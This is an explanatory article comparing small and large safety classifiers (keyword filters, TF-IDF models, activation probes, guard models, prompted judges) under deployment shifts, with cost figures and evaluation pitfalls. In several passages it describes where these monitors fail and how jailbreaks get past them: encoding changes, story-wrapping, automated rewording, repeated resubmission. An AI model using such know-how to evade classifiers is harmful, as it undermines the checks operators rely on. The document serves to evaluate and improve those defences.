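# Small, Interpretable Safety Classifiers Compared with Large Ones When Conditions Change After Deployment

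## What are small and large safety classifiers, and what changes after deployment?

A safety classifier is a program that scores a text for harmfulness or misuse and flags it when the score passes a threshold. Social networks run these classifiers on posts and comments, and chatbot companies run them on users' messages and the chatbot's replies. The operator may block flagged text, send it to a human reviewer, or pass it to a slower, more thorough classifier. What counts as harmful depends on the operator's policy, which may cover threats, hate speech, scams, requests for help with weapons, or "jailbreaks", prompts designed to get a chatbot to ignore its safety training.

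The simplest safety classifiers are lists of forbidden words. The most complex are large language models, which have billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and have learned from enormous amounts of text. Developers build and test every classifier on a fixed set of examples, but the live traffic it handles after deployment differs from that set. Any such difference is a deployment shift. Whether small or large classifiers lose more performance under these shifts matters for cost as well as safety, because a large classifier can cost eighty times as much to run as a small one.

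### The families, in rough order of cost

Most of the timings below come from *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2026). Majhi, Gupta and colleagues sent classifiers one request at a time, running the word-based ones on an ordinary server processor and the neural ones on a graphics card.

1. A keyword filter is a list of words or patterns that flags any text containing a match. It has no trained parameters, and a check takes less than a millisecond.
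2. A TF-IDF classifier is a simple model over word or character counts, weighted so that rare terms count for more. Typical versions use 5,000 to 20,000 features. The fastest one that Majhi and colleagues tried took 3.4 milliseconds, or about $0.17 per million requests. A version built from decision trees took 49 milliseconds and cost $2.77.
3. An embedding classifier is a small classifier over the vector that a pretrained sentence encoder gives a text. The encoder usually has between 20 and 110 million parameters and accounts for nearly all the cost; the part on top may have only a few hundred weights.
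4. An activation probe is a small classifier that reads the internal activations of the language model being monitored, that is, the intermediate numbers the model computes on its way to a reply. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, put the cost of their probes at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost of asking a language model for a verdict.
5. A sparse-feature classifier works on sparse-autoencoder features, the many mostly inactive units into which a second network decomposes activations, ideally one unit per concept. The verdict may use a handful of features, but the decomposing network is big. With activations 4,096 numbers wide and 65,536 features, one of its matrices alone holds about 268 million weights.
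6. A small fine-tuned encoder is a language model of roughly 80 to 200 million parameters that developers have trained further on labelled examples. DeBERTa-v3, with 184 million, took 27.5 milliseconds and cost $7.68 per million requests.
7. A guard model is a language model fine-tuned to label prompts or replies as safe or unsafe, usually with one to eight billion parameters. Llama-Guard-3-1B took 41 milliseconds and WildGuard-7B took 418. A fine-tuned Gemma model with two billion parameters cost $13.54 per million requests.
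8. A prompted judge is a general-purpose language model given a policy in its prompt and asked for a verdict. It can be of any size. Šléher, Brach and colleagues (2025), in *Guarded Query Routing for Large Language Models*, measured 62 milliseconds for an eight-billion-parameter model on their own hardware and 669 for a call over the network to GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model from 2024.

The dollar figures are rough. Majhi and colleagues multiplied the time per request by the hourly rent of a machine, but they used rents for smaller machines than the ones they ran the timings on. Operators also process many requests at once, which lowers the cost per request of any model that runs on a graphics card. Correcting for both would probably leave the classifiers in the same order by cost, but it might change the eightyfold difference between the cheapest TF-IDF classifier and the Gemma model.

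For a chatbot company, it is more useful to measure a classifier by how much computation it adds to that of the model it guards. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues compared separate classifiers of four sizes, which added about 0.6%, 2%, 9% and 25%. They estimated that a probe adds about 0.1%, but call this figure illustrative because the model's architecture is confidential. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* reports 23.7% for the company's earlier production system, which used separate classifiers, and about 1% for its successor, whose first stage is a probe.

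### Compact, sparse and readable

The word "small" is used for three properties that often don't occur together. A classifier is compact if it has few parameters of its own and takes little compute to run. It is sparse if each output depends on only a few inputs or features, with all other weights at zero. It is readable if a person can tell what its parts respond to by looking at them. A short keyword list has all three properties, which may be why people assume that one implies the others.

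The activation probe is the clearest counterexample. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on one layer of Llama-3.3-70B to spot conversations in which a mistake could do significant harm. An activation in that model is a list of 8,192 numbers, so a plain linear probe needs 8,192 weights and a constant, fewer than many TF-IDF classifiers have. McKenzie and colleagues estimate that such a probe uses about a millionth as much compute as a language model for the same task.

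That estimate covers only the probe's own arithmetic, because it assumes the 70-billion-parameter model is already running for a user. An operator using the same probe to screen forum posts would have to run every post through Llama first, which would require the large model's compute. The probe is also not sparse, since it puts a weight on all 8,192 coordinates, and nobody can interpret it by reading the weights, because individual coordinates have no named meaning.

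A TF-IDF classifier is compact without any such dependence, and each of its weights belongs to a word or string of letters that can be looked up. Whether it is sparse depends on how its developers trained it. One common penalty shrinks all the weights but leaves thousands of them nonzero, while another sets most of them to exactly zero. Some design choices can also make the classifier harder to interpret. Majhi and colleagues tested versions whose features are fragments of three to five letters, and one in which 300 decision trees vote. Šléher and colleagues tested a neural network over word counts that answers in under four milliseconds, but its 1,024 hidden units combine the words in ways that can't be understood by inspecting single weights.

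Sparse-feature classifiers have the opposite profile to the probe. Their verdict can rest on ten features with plausible labels, but computing those features requires both the monitored model and the network that decomposes its activations. These classifiers may therefore appeal more to auditors than to engineers on a budget.

### What can change

Live traffic can depart from the training data in at least nine ways.

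| Shift | Everyday example |
|---|---|
| Wording | One customer writes "I'll hurt you", another "you'll regret the day we met" |
| Spelling | Someone types an insult on a phone, with two letters swapped |
| Topic | A filter built on threats and insults meets its first investment scam |
| Source | A filter built on posts from a gaming forum moves to a homework-help app |
| Length | A user pastes a 300-page manual above a one-line question |
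| Language | A customer writes in Slovak to a service whose examples were all in English |
| Share of harmful traffic | A war breaks out and violent footage floods in |
| Meaning of the policy | A platform decides to allow posts that it used to remove |
| Deliberate evasion | A banned seller keeps rewriting an advertisement until one version gets through |

Changes in wording, spelling, topic, source, length and language alter the texts but not the rule for labelling them. A change in the share of harmful traffic alters only how often harmful texts appear. For example, Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) shows that violent and graphic content on Facebook rose from 0.15–0.16% in the last quarter of 2025 to 0.20–0.21% in the second quarter of 2026, which the company attributes to real-world events.

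A new policy can change the correct label for a post, so a classifier that still gives the old label is now wrong. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* reports that Meta rewrote its hate-speech rules to allow posts targeting immigrants and LGBTQ people. After a change like that, the operator of a keyword filter deletes some lines and the operator of a prompted judge edits the prompt, but the operator of a trained classifier needs new labels.

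Researchers imitate these shifts in experiments. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, reworded both harmful and harmless requests and made some of the harmless ones sound alarming, so that unusual phrasing did not always indicate harm in the test. Kramár and colleagues trained on ordinary traffic from one Google product and tested on traffic from another. They also built harmless prompts averaging more than 900,000 tokens (a token is a word or piece of a word) to test the effect of length alone. Šléher and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise English questions about law, finance and health, then tested them on offensive posts in Danish and Slovak.

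These imitations seldom isolate one change, because data from a new source nearly always differs in topic, length and share of harmful items. Majhi and colleagues tested their classifiers on five collections of harmful prompts not seen in training. The resulting test set was 97% harmful, compared with 55% for their ordinary test set. A lower score on the new set could come from unfamiliar phrasing or, on some measures, simply from the higher share of harmful prompts.

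Deliberate evasion differs from the other eight changes because the people sending the traffic respond to the classifier. An evader who fails can try again and needs to succeed only once, so a classifier's average performance on a fixed set of old attacks may be a poor guide to how it will handle the next one. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues give this warning about their own results because the people whose attacks they used as test data had been attacking other classifiers.

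### The measures

Recall is the share of harmful items that a classifier flags, and the miss rate is the remainder. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags. Precision is the share of flags that are right; Meta, for instance, reports a precision of around 91% for its enforcement on Facebook as a whole. F1 combines precision P and recall R in a single number,

F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

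which is high only if both are high.

Most classifiers produce a score, and the operator chooses the threshold above which a score becomes a flag. Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false-positive rate. Kramár and colleagues chose their threshold by minimising a weighted sum of errors, with weights of 50 for a false alarm on ordinary traffic, 5 for a missed attack, and 2 for a false alarm on a harmless question about computer security. Another team could defend different weights, which would change the threshold and therefore which inputs the classifier flags.

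AUROC does not require choosing a threshold. It is the probability that a random harmful item scores above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking.

A classifier is calibrated if its scores can be read as probabilities, so that nine in ten items scoring 0.9 are harmful. Calibration matters most in a cascade, where a classifier that uses little compute decides the clear cases and passes uncertain ones to a classifier that uses more, because the score is used to identify the uncertain cases. McKenzie and colleagues found that their probes were imperfectly calibrated, so their cascade passed on the conversations with scores nearest the median rather than nearest 0.5.

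### Why rare harm makes false alarms decisive

Harmful prompts are usually a tiny share of traffic. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.01% of messages, or 100 in a million, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. If harmful prompts are just as rare, a classifier with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate would flag 90 of the 100 harmful prompts in a million. It would also flag about 10,000 of the 999,900 harmless ones, so about one in every 112 flagged prompts would be harmful.

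Cut the false-positive rate to 0.1% and about 1,000 false flags remain, so that one flag in twelve is right. Only at about 0.01% do true and false flags come out nearly even. For a share π of harmful traffic, recall R and false-positive rate F, the general formula is

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F).

Precision therefore changes with π, even if the classifier treats every text as before. With a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, a rise in harmful traffic from 0.15% to 0.20% of the total, about the size of Facebook's rise, lifts precision from 57% to 64%. An operator watching only precision might conclude that the classifier had improved.

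F1 also depends on the share of prompts that are harmful. The classifier with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate has an F1 of 0.94 on a test set that is half harmful, but 0.018 on the million prompts above. On Majhi and colleagues' test set, which is 97% harmful, a classifier that flags everything gets an F1 of 0.985. PromptGuard-86M, a guard model, got 0.984 on that set even though it flagged all 100 harmless prompts.

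Calibration worsens in the same way. If a score of 0.9 is accurate on a test set where half the prompts are harmful, the same score corresponds to roughly a 0.09% probability of harm where one prompt in 10,000 is harmful.

The rate of false flags an operator can tolerate depends on what a flag does. Even 0.1% may be too high if a flag blocks a user's request, but several per cent may be fine if it only triggers a second classifier.

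### Comparing at the same false-positive rate

Any classifier catches more harmful text if it flags more text overall. Recall of 95% for one classifier and 85% for another therefore doesn't show which is better unless both flag the same share of harmless text. Mishra and colleagues match their classifiers this way. They treat a chatbot's own refusals as a detector, count how many harmless prompts it refuses, and set each rival's threshold to flag the same number. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) sets the two systems in its first comparison to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. A prompted judge that answers only yes or no has no adjustable threshold, so the other classifier's threshold must be set to match the judge's rate of flagging harmless text.

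AUROC is a poor substitute for the detection rate at a low false-positive rate, because it weights all false-positive rates from 0 to 100% equally. Rates below 1%, where most operators have to work, get only a hundredth of the weight. McKenzie and colleagues' probes averaged an AUROC above 0.91, but at a false-positive rate of 1%, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes conversations and the best language model caught 55%. The choice of measure can also reverse a ranking. Their probes outperformed a prompted Llama-3.1-8B on AUROC but did worse than it at a 1% false-positive rate.

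Low false-positive rates are hard to measure. With 1,000 harmless test items, a rate of 0.1% means one expected false flag, and chance could easily make it none or three. With only 100 harmless items, the measured rate cannot fall between zero and 1%. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues compromise by computing AUROC on a logarithmic scale between false-positive rates of 0.1% and 10%, which gives more weight to low rates without relying on a single one.

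A false-positive rate also depends on the kind of harmless text being tested. In Kramár and colleagues' tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 0.3% of ordinary short prompts and 14% of harmless questions about computer security. One of their probes flagged about 1% of harmless short prompts and 82% of harmless very long ones at the same threshold. A classifier can fail after a shift in two ways. Its ranking may get worse, so that harmful and harmless scores overlap. Or the ranking may hold while all the scores move past the old threshold, in which case resetting the threshold corrects most of the errors. A comparison that resets thresholds to match false-positive rates on the shifted data measures only the ranking, so it overstates the performance of any classifier whose operator would not have known to reset the threshold.

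### Two opposed expectations

Even a small classifier can learn a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no real connection with harm. A model with few weights has less room to memorise the accidents of its training data, which is a reasonable argument that it should cope better with change, but a shortcut may need only one weight. If all the harmful examples came from one forum and all the harmless ones from an encyclopaedia, a TF-IDF classifier could get a perfect score by detecting forum slang.

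The argument for large classifiers is that a model trained on much of the internet has been exposed to thousands of phrasings of the same request, so a new one should not cause an error. Kramár and colleagues call large language models "inherently more robust to distribution shifts due to their generality", though they present this more as a premise than a finding. In their tests, a prompted Gemini model had the lowest overall error, but no method was best on every kind of shift. Large models can still learn shortcuts when developers fine-tune them on a narrow set of labels.

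Testing either expectation requires training the classifiers on the same labelled examples. Otherwise, an effect of the data could be mistaken for an effect of size. Mishra and colleagues do this for their TF-IDF classifiers, embedding classifiers and probes, but their guard model, Llama Guard 3, had been trained separately. Majhi and colleagues also trained small and large classifiers on shared data, and neither expectation fully held. The fine-tuned language models did better on harmful prompts from unfamiliar sources, while the classifiers that count words and letters did better when the spelling was garbled.

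## How do word-based filters decide, and where do they fail?

Keyword filters and TF-IDF classifiers label a text based on the words or letter sequences in it, without representing what its sentences mean. This makes them fast and easy to inspect, but it also causes most of their errors.

### Matching words and patterns

A keyword filter converts the text to a standard form, usually by making every letter lowercase. It then searches for each entry on its list and flags the text if it finds one. An entry can be a single word or a pattern, such as "hurt" followed within three words by "you". That pattern flags "I will hurt you", but it also flags a nurse's "this won't hurt you" and misses "I will hrut you". Because the filter produces no score, the operator has no threshold to adjust and can only edit the list.

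Majhi and colleagues wrote patterns to match phrases typical of attempts to override a chatbot's instructions. In a test set from unfamiliar sources, the patterns matched one of 3,196 malicious prompts and none of 100 harmless ones, but they were less precise elsewhere. On more familiar prompts, running the patterns before a trained classifier lowered its F1 from 0.968 to 0.909, probably because the patterns misclassified many of those prompts.

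### Scoring with TF-IDF

A TF-IDF classifier replaces the yes-or-no match with a weighted sum. The name stands for "term frequency–inverse document frequency". For a word t in a text d, the classifier computes

x(t, d) = tf(t, d) × ln(N / df(t)),

where tf(t, d) is the number of times the word occurs in the text, N is the number of training texts, and df(t) is the number of training texts that contain the word. A word that occurs in every training text gets ln(1) = 0, while a rare word gets a high value.

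Logistic regression, a standard way to fit such a classifier, gives each word a weight w(t) and adds a constant b. The sum z is then converted into a probability of harm p:

z = b + Σ w(t) × x(t, d)

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Training adjusts the weights and the constant until p is high for the harmful training texts and low for the harmless ones. Words that occur mostly in harmful texts get positive weights, and words that occur mostly in harmless texts get negative ones.

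Suppose a developer trains a filter on 10,000 texts, most of them harmless, and gets a constant of −3. The table below shows how the filter would score the threat "I will hurt you and burn your house", using invented weights. Words such as "I" and "you" are about equally common in harmful and harmless texts, so their weights are zero.

| Word | Training texts that contain it | ln(N / df) | Weight | Contribution |
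|---|---|---|---|---|
| hurt | 100 | 4.6 | 0.9 | 4.1 |
| burn | 200 | 3.9 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| house | 500 | 3.0 | −0.2 | −0.6 |

The contributions add up to 5.5, so z = 5.5 − 3 = 2.5 and p = 0.92. With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier flags the text.

The classifier would pass the paraphrased threat "Your place goes up in flames with you inside" as harmless if "flames" never occurred in the training texts and the other words appeared equally often in harmful and harmless ones. No word would then contribute to the score, so z = −3 and p = 0.05.

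The software drops "flames" before computing the sum because the classifier's vocabulary contains only words from its training texts. The resulting 5% reflects a lack of evidence, but a weather report might get the same score. An operator who sends scores near 50% to human reviewers would therefore not send them this threat.

If half the training texts are harmful, the constant may instead lie near zero, and a text made up entirely of unknown words would then get an uncertain score. But real prompts nearly always contain some familiar words. If a new attack begins "write a short guide", and those words occurred mostly in harmless training texts, their negative weights lower the score while the alarming new words contribute nothing.

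Developers can add some context by also counting pairs of neighbouring words, so that "hurt you" has its own weight, separate from "hurt". This helps with familiar phrasings, but a pair is rarer than either of its words, so a paraphrase is even less likely to contain a pair from the training data than a single word from it.

When a filter finds no evidence in a question, its decision depends on how developers set up the task. Šléher and colleagues built a word-count network that scored each question separately for law, finance and health. If no score reached a threshold, the system rejected the question as unfamiliar, so unknown words tended to lead to rejection instead of approval. Without training on any examples of questions to reject, the network reached 88% accuracy, compared with 91% for the best language model. This method suits a service that covers a few topics, but a general-purpose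 chatbot using it would reject many harmless questions on new subjects.

### Letter fragments and misspelling

Misspelling is an easier problem than paraphrase, because most of the original letters remain. Some TF-IDF classifiers count character n-grams, which are overlapping fragments of n letters, instead of whole words or alongside them. "Violence" contains 15 fragments of three to five letters, including "vio", "iole" and "lence", and the misspelling "violense" shares nine of them. A classifier that counts only whole words would treat "violense" as an unknown word, but one that counts fragments can still use the nine shared fragments.

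Fragments also connect related words, such as "violent" and "violence", which share nine fragments. But they connect unrelated words too, and "violent" shares three with "violin". They don't help with the paraphrase above, since "flames" and "burn" have no three-letter sequence in common. They also handle misspelling only to a limited extent. Changing one letter in the middle of a long word alters three of its three-letter fragments and five of its five-letter ones, so a few changes can leave hardly any intact.

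### Word-based classifiers against language models

Majhi and colleagues compared these methods with language models on nine public collections of prompts. After they removed duplicates, 43,523 prompts remained. They ran three tests:

- **Familiar sources.** They mixed all nine collections, then used 70% of the prompts for training, 15% for tuning and 15% for testing.
- **Held-out sources.** They trained on four collections and tested on the other five, which contained 3,196 malicious prompts and 100 harmless ones.
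- **Altered spelling.** They took the prompts from the first test and added typos, look-alike symbols and invisible characters.

The word-based classifiers included support vector machines (SVMs), which compute a weighted sum as logistic regression does, and LightGBM, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. All the word-based classifiers also used eight simple measurements of the prompt, such as its length and share of capital letters. The language models were DeBERTa-v3, Gemma-2B and Mamba-130M, which has 129 million parameters and reads a text in sequence while keeping a running summary. The table gives their F1 scores and costs.

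| Classifier | Familiar sources | Held-out sources | Altered spelling | Cost per million requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM on words | 0.964 | 0.424 | 0.910 | $0.17 |
| LightGBM | 0.968 | 0.412 | 0.948 | $2.77 |
| Mamba-130M | 0.960 | 0.981 | 0.927 | $6.80 |
| DeBERTa-v3 | 0.963 | 0.645 | 0.684 | $7.68 |
| Gemma-2B | 0.974 | 0.795 | 0.687 | $13.54 |

The choice of classifier hardly affects accuracy on familiar sources. LightGBM scores within 0.006 of Gemma at about a fifth of the cost, and the SVM does almost as well at an eightieth of Gemma's cost. On held-out sources, both word-based classifiers lose more than half their F1, while Gemma loses less than a fifth. When spelling is altered, however, LightGBM leads Gemma by 0.261.

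Majhi and colleagues also trained logistic regressions on different numbers of TF-IDF features and found that a larger vocabulary did not help with held-out sources. On familiar sources, F1 rose steadily from 0.896 with 100 features to 0.962 with 20,000. On held-out sources, it peaked at 0.392 with 500 features and fell to 0.303 with 20,000. Many of the extra words were apparently typical of the training collections rather than of attacks in general.

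### Problems with the held-out test

Most prompts in this set are malicious, so flagging every prompt would score 0.985, higher than any classifier in the table. Recall, the share of malicious prompts caught, is therefore easier to interpret. The SVM on words caught 27%, LightGBM 26%, DeBERTa 48% and Gemma 67%. The random forest version, in which 300 decision trees vote, caught only 6%.

Even these figures compare the classifiers at different false-positive rates. The published precision and recall imply that LightGBM flagged about three of the 100 harmless prompts and Gemma about 22. A lower threshold would have raised LightGBM's recall, so the 41-percentage-point difference probably overstates Gemma's advantage. All 100 harmless prompts also came from a single collection, which makes the false-positive rates unreliable.

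The kind of attack also changed. The training collections contain many elaborate prompts that tell a chatbot to ignore its rules or play a character, while the held-out collections are mostly plain requests for harmful information. A classifier of any size that learned to detect the elaborate instructions could miss a plain request. The test therefore changes both the wording and, partly, the definition of what to flag.

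Majhi and colleagues report that 72% of the held-out attacks received a confident "harmless" verdict, meaning a score below 0.35, but their own counts put the figure at 60% at most. The 72% is based on 2,307 prompts, which are all the attacks that the word-based stage of their pipeline missed. Of these, 397 had scores uncertain enough that the pipeline passed them to Mamba, which caught them. That leaves at most 1,910 confident misses, still a majority of the attacks, as expected from how the filter scores unknown words.

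### Which models had seen the test material?

The altered-spelling scores need a larger correction. Majhi and colleagues say they tested classifiers trained on normal spelling, but their appendices report a LightGBM model that scored 0.970 on familiar sources, 0.991 on held-out sources and only about 0.35 on altered spelling. One would expect these scores from a model trained on all nine collections with normal spelling. The LightGBM model that scored 0.948 was therefore almost certainly trained on altered spelling.

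Gemma's 0.687 appears to come from training on normal spelling. If so, the fair comparison is with LightGBM's score of about 0.35, and the word-based classifier does much worse than Gemma, not better. The 0.948 still shows that a small classifier can learn to handle a particular kind of garbling if its developers have examples of it. Letter fragments seem to help, since the SVM on fragments scored only 0.026 lower on altered spelling than on normal spelling, while the SVM on words scored 0.054 lower. It is less clear whether fragments would protect a classifier that had never trained on such text.

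In the same appendix results, scores depend heavily on whether the training data included the "held-out" sources. LightGBM scores 0.412 without them and 0.991 with them. Gemma rises from 0.795 to 0.997 and DeBERTa from 0.645 to 0.969. The mixed training set is a random 70% of prompts from all nine collections, so it probably contained most of the held-out test prompts word for word.

This casts doubt on Mamba's 0.981, which Majhi and colleagues attribute to the model capturing the intent behind a prompt. They used one trained version of Mamba for all three tests and do not say that its training excluded the five held-out collections. Its score is within the range of scores from models trained on those collections. Mamba also flagged 42 of the 100 harmless prompts. Without results from a version trained only on the other four collections, its score is not evidence that Mamba is robust to new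 sources.

### A second comparison, with mostly harmless prompts

*Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* (Zizzo, Cornacchia and colleagues at IBM, 2025) tested classifiers on 10,327 harmless prompts and 376 malicious ones from datasets not used in training. A random forest that used single words as its input caught 40% of the attacks in these new datasets, down from 62% in datasets it had trained on. DeBERTa's detection rate fell less, from 96% to 91%.

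The random forest had higher precision than DeBERTa on the new datasets, where it flagged about two harmless prompts and DeBERTa flagged about 300. The random forest also still ranked most attacks above most harmless prompts, with an AUROC of 0.951 against DeBERTa's 0.976. Many of its misses therefore came from a threshold that was too high for the new data.

Both studies found that word-based classifiers missed most attacks from unfamiliar sources at the thresholds their developers had chosen. The IBM result suggests that resetting the threshold could reduce the number missed, but an operator would need labelled examples of the new traffic to know where to set it.

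### False flags on quotation, dialect and identity terms

Word-based filters also flag harmless texts that contain the same words as harmful ones. Suppose someone writes "He said 'I will hurt you and burn your house' and I'm scared". The three weighted words contribute 5.5 as before, so the classifier flags the victim's message unless "scared" or another word has a strongly negative weight. A keyword filter flags it regardless of the other words, because one match is enough. Counter-speech, which quotes or repeats hateful language in order to oppose it, causes the same problem.

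Identity terms such as "gay" or "Muslim" are harmless, but they can acquire positive weights from the training data. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) reports that in HateXplain, a collection of labelled social media posts, 85% of the sentences containing neutral terms for marginalised groups were labelled "hate speech". A classifier trained on such data can lower its training error by using a shortcut, treating the terms themselves as evidence of hate. It can treat dialect the same way. The paper cites earlier work by Sap and colleagues, who found that features of African American English correlated with hate-speech labels more strongly than features of white-aligned English.

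In 2021, Paul Röttger and colleagues published HateCheck, a set of 3,728 short test cases designed to expose such errors. Its 29 groups of cases each test one ability, such as distinguishing hate speech from a quotation that condemns it. Like simple word counts, the fine-tuned language models of the time had trouble with counter-speech and with reclaimed slurs, which members of a targeted group use for themselves. So did Perspective, Google's service for scoring toxic comments.

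In 2024, Hartmann and colleagues sent about five million queries to moderation services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and to Perspective. Google's service flagged 385 of 400 test sentences about Jewish people, although half of the 400 were harmless. Across the services, replacing a majority-group term with "gay" raised the hate score by an average of 0.24.

To find out what caused the false flags, two of the researchers examined 928 of them by hand, using estimates of how much each word had contributed to the score. The share that were neutral sentences, apparently flagged only for an identity term, ranged from 6% for Perspective to 27% for Microsoft. Counter-speech accounted for 6–9%, dialect for 1–7% and reclaimed slurs for up to 10%. These are shares of each service's false flags, so they do not measure how often the services flag such texts. Categorising the texts also took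 judgement, and the two researchers agreed only moderately when they coded the same examples separately.

A raised score becomes a false flag only if it crosses the threshold, and a threshold that works well on average can produce very poor results for one group. *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs* (Becker, Jongen and colleagues, 2026) chose thresholds that maximised overall F1. At those thresholds, Perspective correctly flagged 87 hateful texts in the category for gay people but wrongly flagged 508 harmless ones. The paper attributes this problem to its new thresholds because it did not appear in the results of the earlier study being repeated.

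Recent language models make fewer of these errors. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) prompted four commercial models to identify hate speech in HateCheck. All four had a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on hateful and harmless cases) above 0.95. One model, GLM-5.3-Flash, flagged 10.4% of harmless statements about Black people and no more than 3.6% for any other group. This gap seems to come at least partly from HateCheck, which includes reclaimed slurs for only some groups. Those slurs accounted for eight of the model's 13 false flags on statements about Black people.

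Wang and Song therefore compared sentences that were identical except for the group named. The difference for GLM shrank to 3.6 percentage points, and most such differences in the other models disappeared. Differences in how often the models missed hateful statements were more persistent. One model missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same statements about other groups.

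Quotation remained difficult for at least one of the four models. MiniMax M3.1 Flash flagged 27 of 173 texts that quoted hate speech to challenge it. Its explanations identified the offensive phrase as a quotation but still treated the text as hateful. If those explanations reflect how the model reached its verdicts, it identified the quotations but applied the wrong rule to them.

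## Do large guard models judge meaning, or do they learn shortcuts too?

Guard models and prompted judges process whole sentences, so they can distinguish "I will hurt you" from "this won't hurt you", which a classifier that adds up scores for single words can't do reliably. Recent tests confirm this ability, but they also show that a large model can base its verdict on a feature unrelated to harm.

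### How a guard model gives a verdict

A language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To get a verdict, the operator's software fills a template with a policy, the text to be checked and a request for a one-word answer. The model's layers combine information from all of these words, so the probabilities for the answer depend on the whole text and on the policy. The software then compares two of them:

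score = log P(unsafe) − log P(safe)

Suppose the model gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.60 and "safe" 0.15, with the remaining 0.25 spread over other tokens. The score is ln(0.60 / 0.15) = 1.39. Logistic regression turns its weighted sum into a probability with the logistic function, and the same function turns this score into a 0.80 probability of harm. A guard and a TF-IDF classifier therefore differ only in how they compute the score.

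*Shieldstral* (Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues, 2026) uses this method for a guard with three billion parameters. The guard's verdict words are "yes" and "no", and its threshold of 0.5 corresponds to a score of zero. Other guards write out a structured label, which takes longer because they produce it one token at a time. *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) timed both kinds on short texts. ShieldGemma, a 27-billion-parameter guard that answers with one word, took 85 milliseconds, while the four-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard, which writes out a label, took 421 milliseconds. Guards that write out their reasoning before the verdict also take longer with each extra token.

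### Fixed policies and policies read each time

Developers train a typical guard to apply a list of harm categories they have chosen. The guard then labels a question about hacking the same way whether it comes from a tool for security researchers or a mental-health service. A prompted judge receives the policy in its prompt with every text, so developers can add a rule without retraining, but rewording the prompt can also change verdicts by accident.

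Some newer guards combine the two approaches, because their developers train them to follow whatever policy the operator supplies. Shieldstral learned to do this from 54.1 million examples, many of which pair one text with several questions. For instance, the right answer for a message about setting a building on fire is "yes" when the question is about physical violence and "no" when it is about a neighbouring category. A model that answered "yes" to anything harmful would get the second question wrong.

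Calvi and colleagues tested the resulting model on categories designed separately from the training categories. A version trained only on public safety datasets caught 46% of the violations in a validation set. Its F1 was 61%, lower than the roughly 77% that flagging every text would have scored. Adding the paired examples raised F1 to 84%. On the final test, the finished model reached 91.3%, compared with 94.1% for gpt-oss-safeguard-20B, an OpenAI guard that reasons about the supplied policy before answering. Language models wrote the test texts by much the same method as the training texts, so an operator's real policy, with its exceptions and grey areas, may be harder to follow.

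In OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), the 20-billion-parameter version of gpt-oss-safeguard scored 43.6% on an internal test of labelling under several policies, and the 120-billion-parameter version scored 46.3%. The company's general-purpose gpt-5-thinking scored 43.2%.

### The BELLS evaluation and the case for general capability

The best-known evidence for using general models as judges comes from BELLS, a benchmark that the French AI safety centre CeSIA published in *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* (2025). It contains 990 direct prompts in 11 categories of harm, split equally between harmless, borderline and harmful. It also contains more than 5,000 versions that use jailbreak techniques, such as changing the text's encoding, wrapping the request in a story, or having another model search for an effective wording. A detector might confuse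 whether a request is harmful with whether it looks like an attack, and this design separates the two.

In January and February 2025, the researchers compared specialised products, including Meta's Prompt Guard, ProtectAI's LLM Guard and NVIDIA's NeMo, with general models such as GPT-4, Claude 3.5 and Grok 2. They prompted the general models to classify each request as harmful or benign. False flags on harmless direct prompts counted for half of the overall score, while detection of direct harmful prompts and detection of jailbreaks counted for a quarter each.

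The general models outscored the specialised products. LLM Guard and Prompt Guard caught none of the direct requests in some of the most dangerous categories, including malware. LLM Guard did well against some elaborate jailbreaks, but its detection rate fell to zero on prompts that used a different encoding. Some products also flagged harmless requests, even one for a hot chocolate recipe, if they came in a jailbreak template. These detectors had apparently learned what known attacks look like, a shortcut that leads to both missed harmful requests and false alarms.

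*The bitter lesson of misuse detection* applies the computer scientist Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson" to safety classifiers. Sutton's lesson is that general methods which exploit more computing power tend to beat specialised ones. A harmful request can concern any subject and take any form, so recognising it requires broad knowledge, which narrow training on known attacks doesn't supply.

But part of the gap has a simpler cause. Prompt Guard fails to flag plainly worded harmful questions because its developers built it to detect jailbreaks and injected instructions. The researchers answer that a deployed filter has to handle both kinds of prompt. That matters to anyone choosing a product, but it is little evidence of how well specialised training could work. Llama Guard 4 is a better test, because Meta trained it to recognise harmful content, and it still did worse than every prompted general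 model on direct prompts. NeMo, the best specialised product on these prompts, is itself a prompted general model, GPT-3.5 Turbo.

General-purpose models also had problems as judges. The researchers excluded Meta's general-purpose Llama models because they failed to answer the classification question more than half the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's responses were inconsistent with its own classifications on about 30% of prompts. For example, it sometimes answered a request that it had classified as harmful. A chatbot company may therefore benefit from a separate judging step even if the same model does both jobs.

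Specialised guards have since caught up with general models on content moderation. *BELLS-O* (2026), a successor benchmark, covers 33 systems from 17 developers, including general models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The best specialised and the best general systems detected 93–96% of harmful content, with similarly low false-positive rates. The typical specialised system was about five times as fast.

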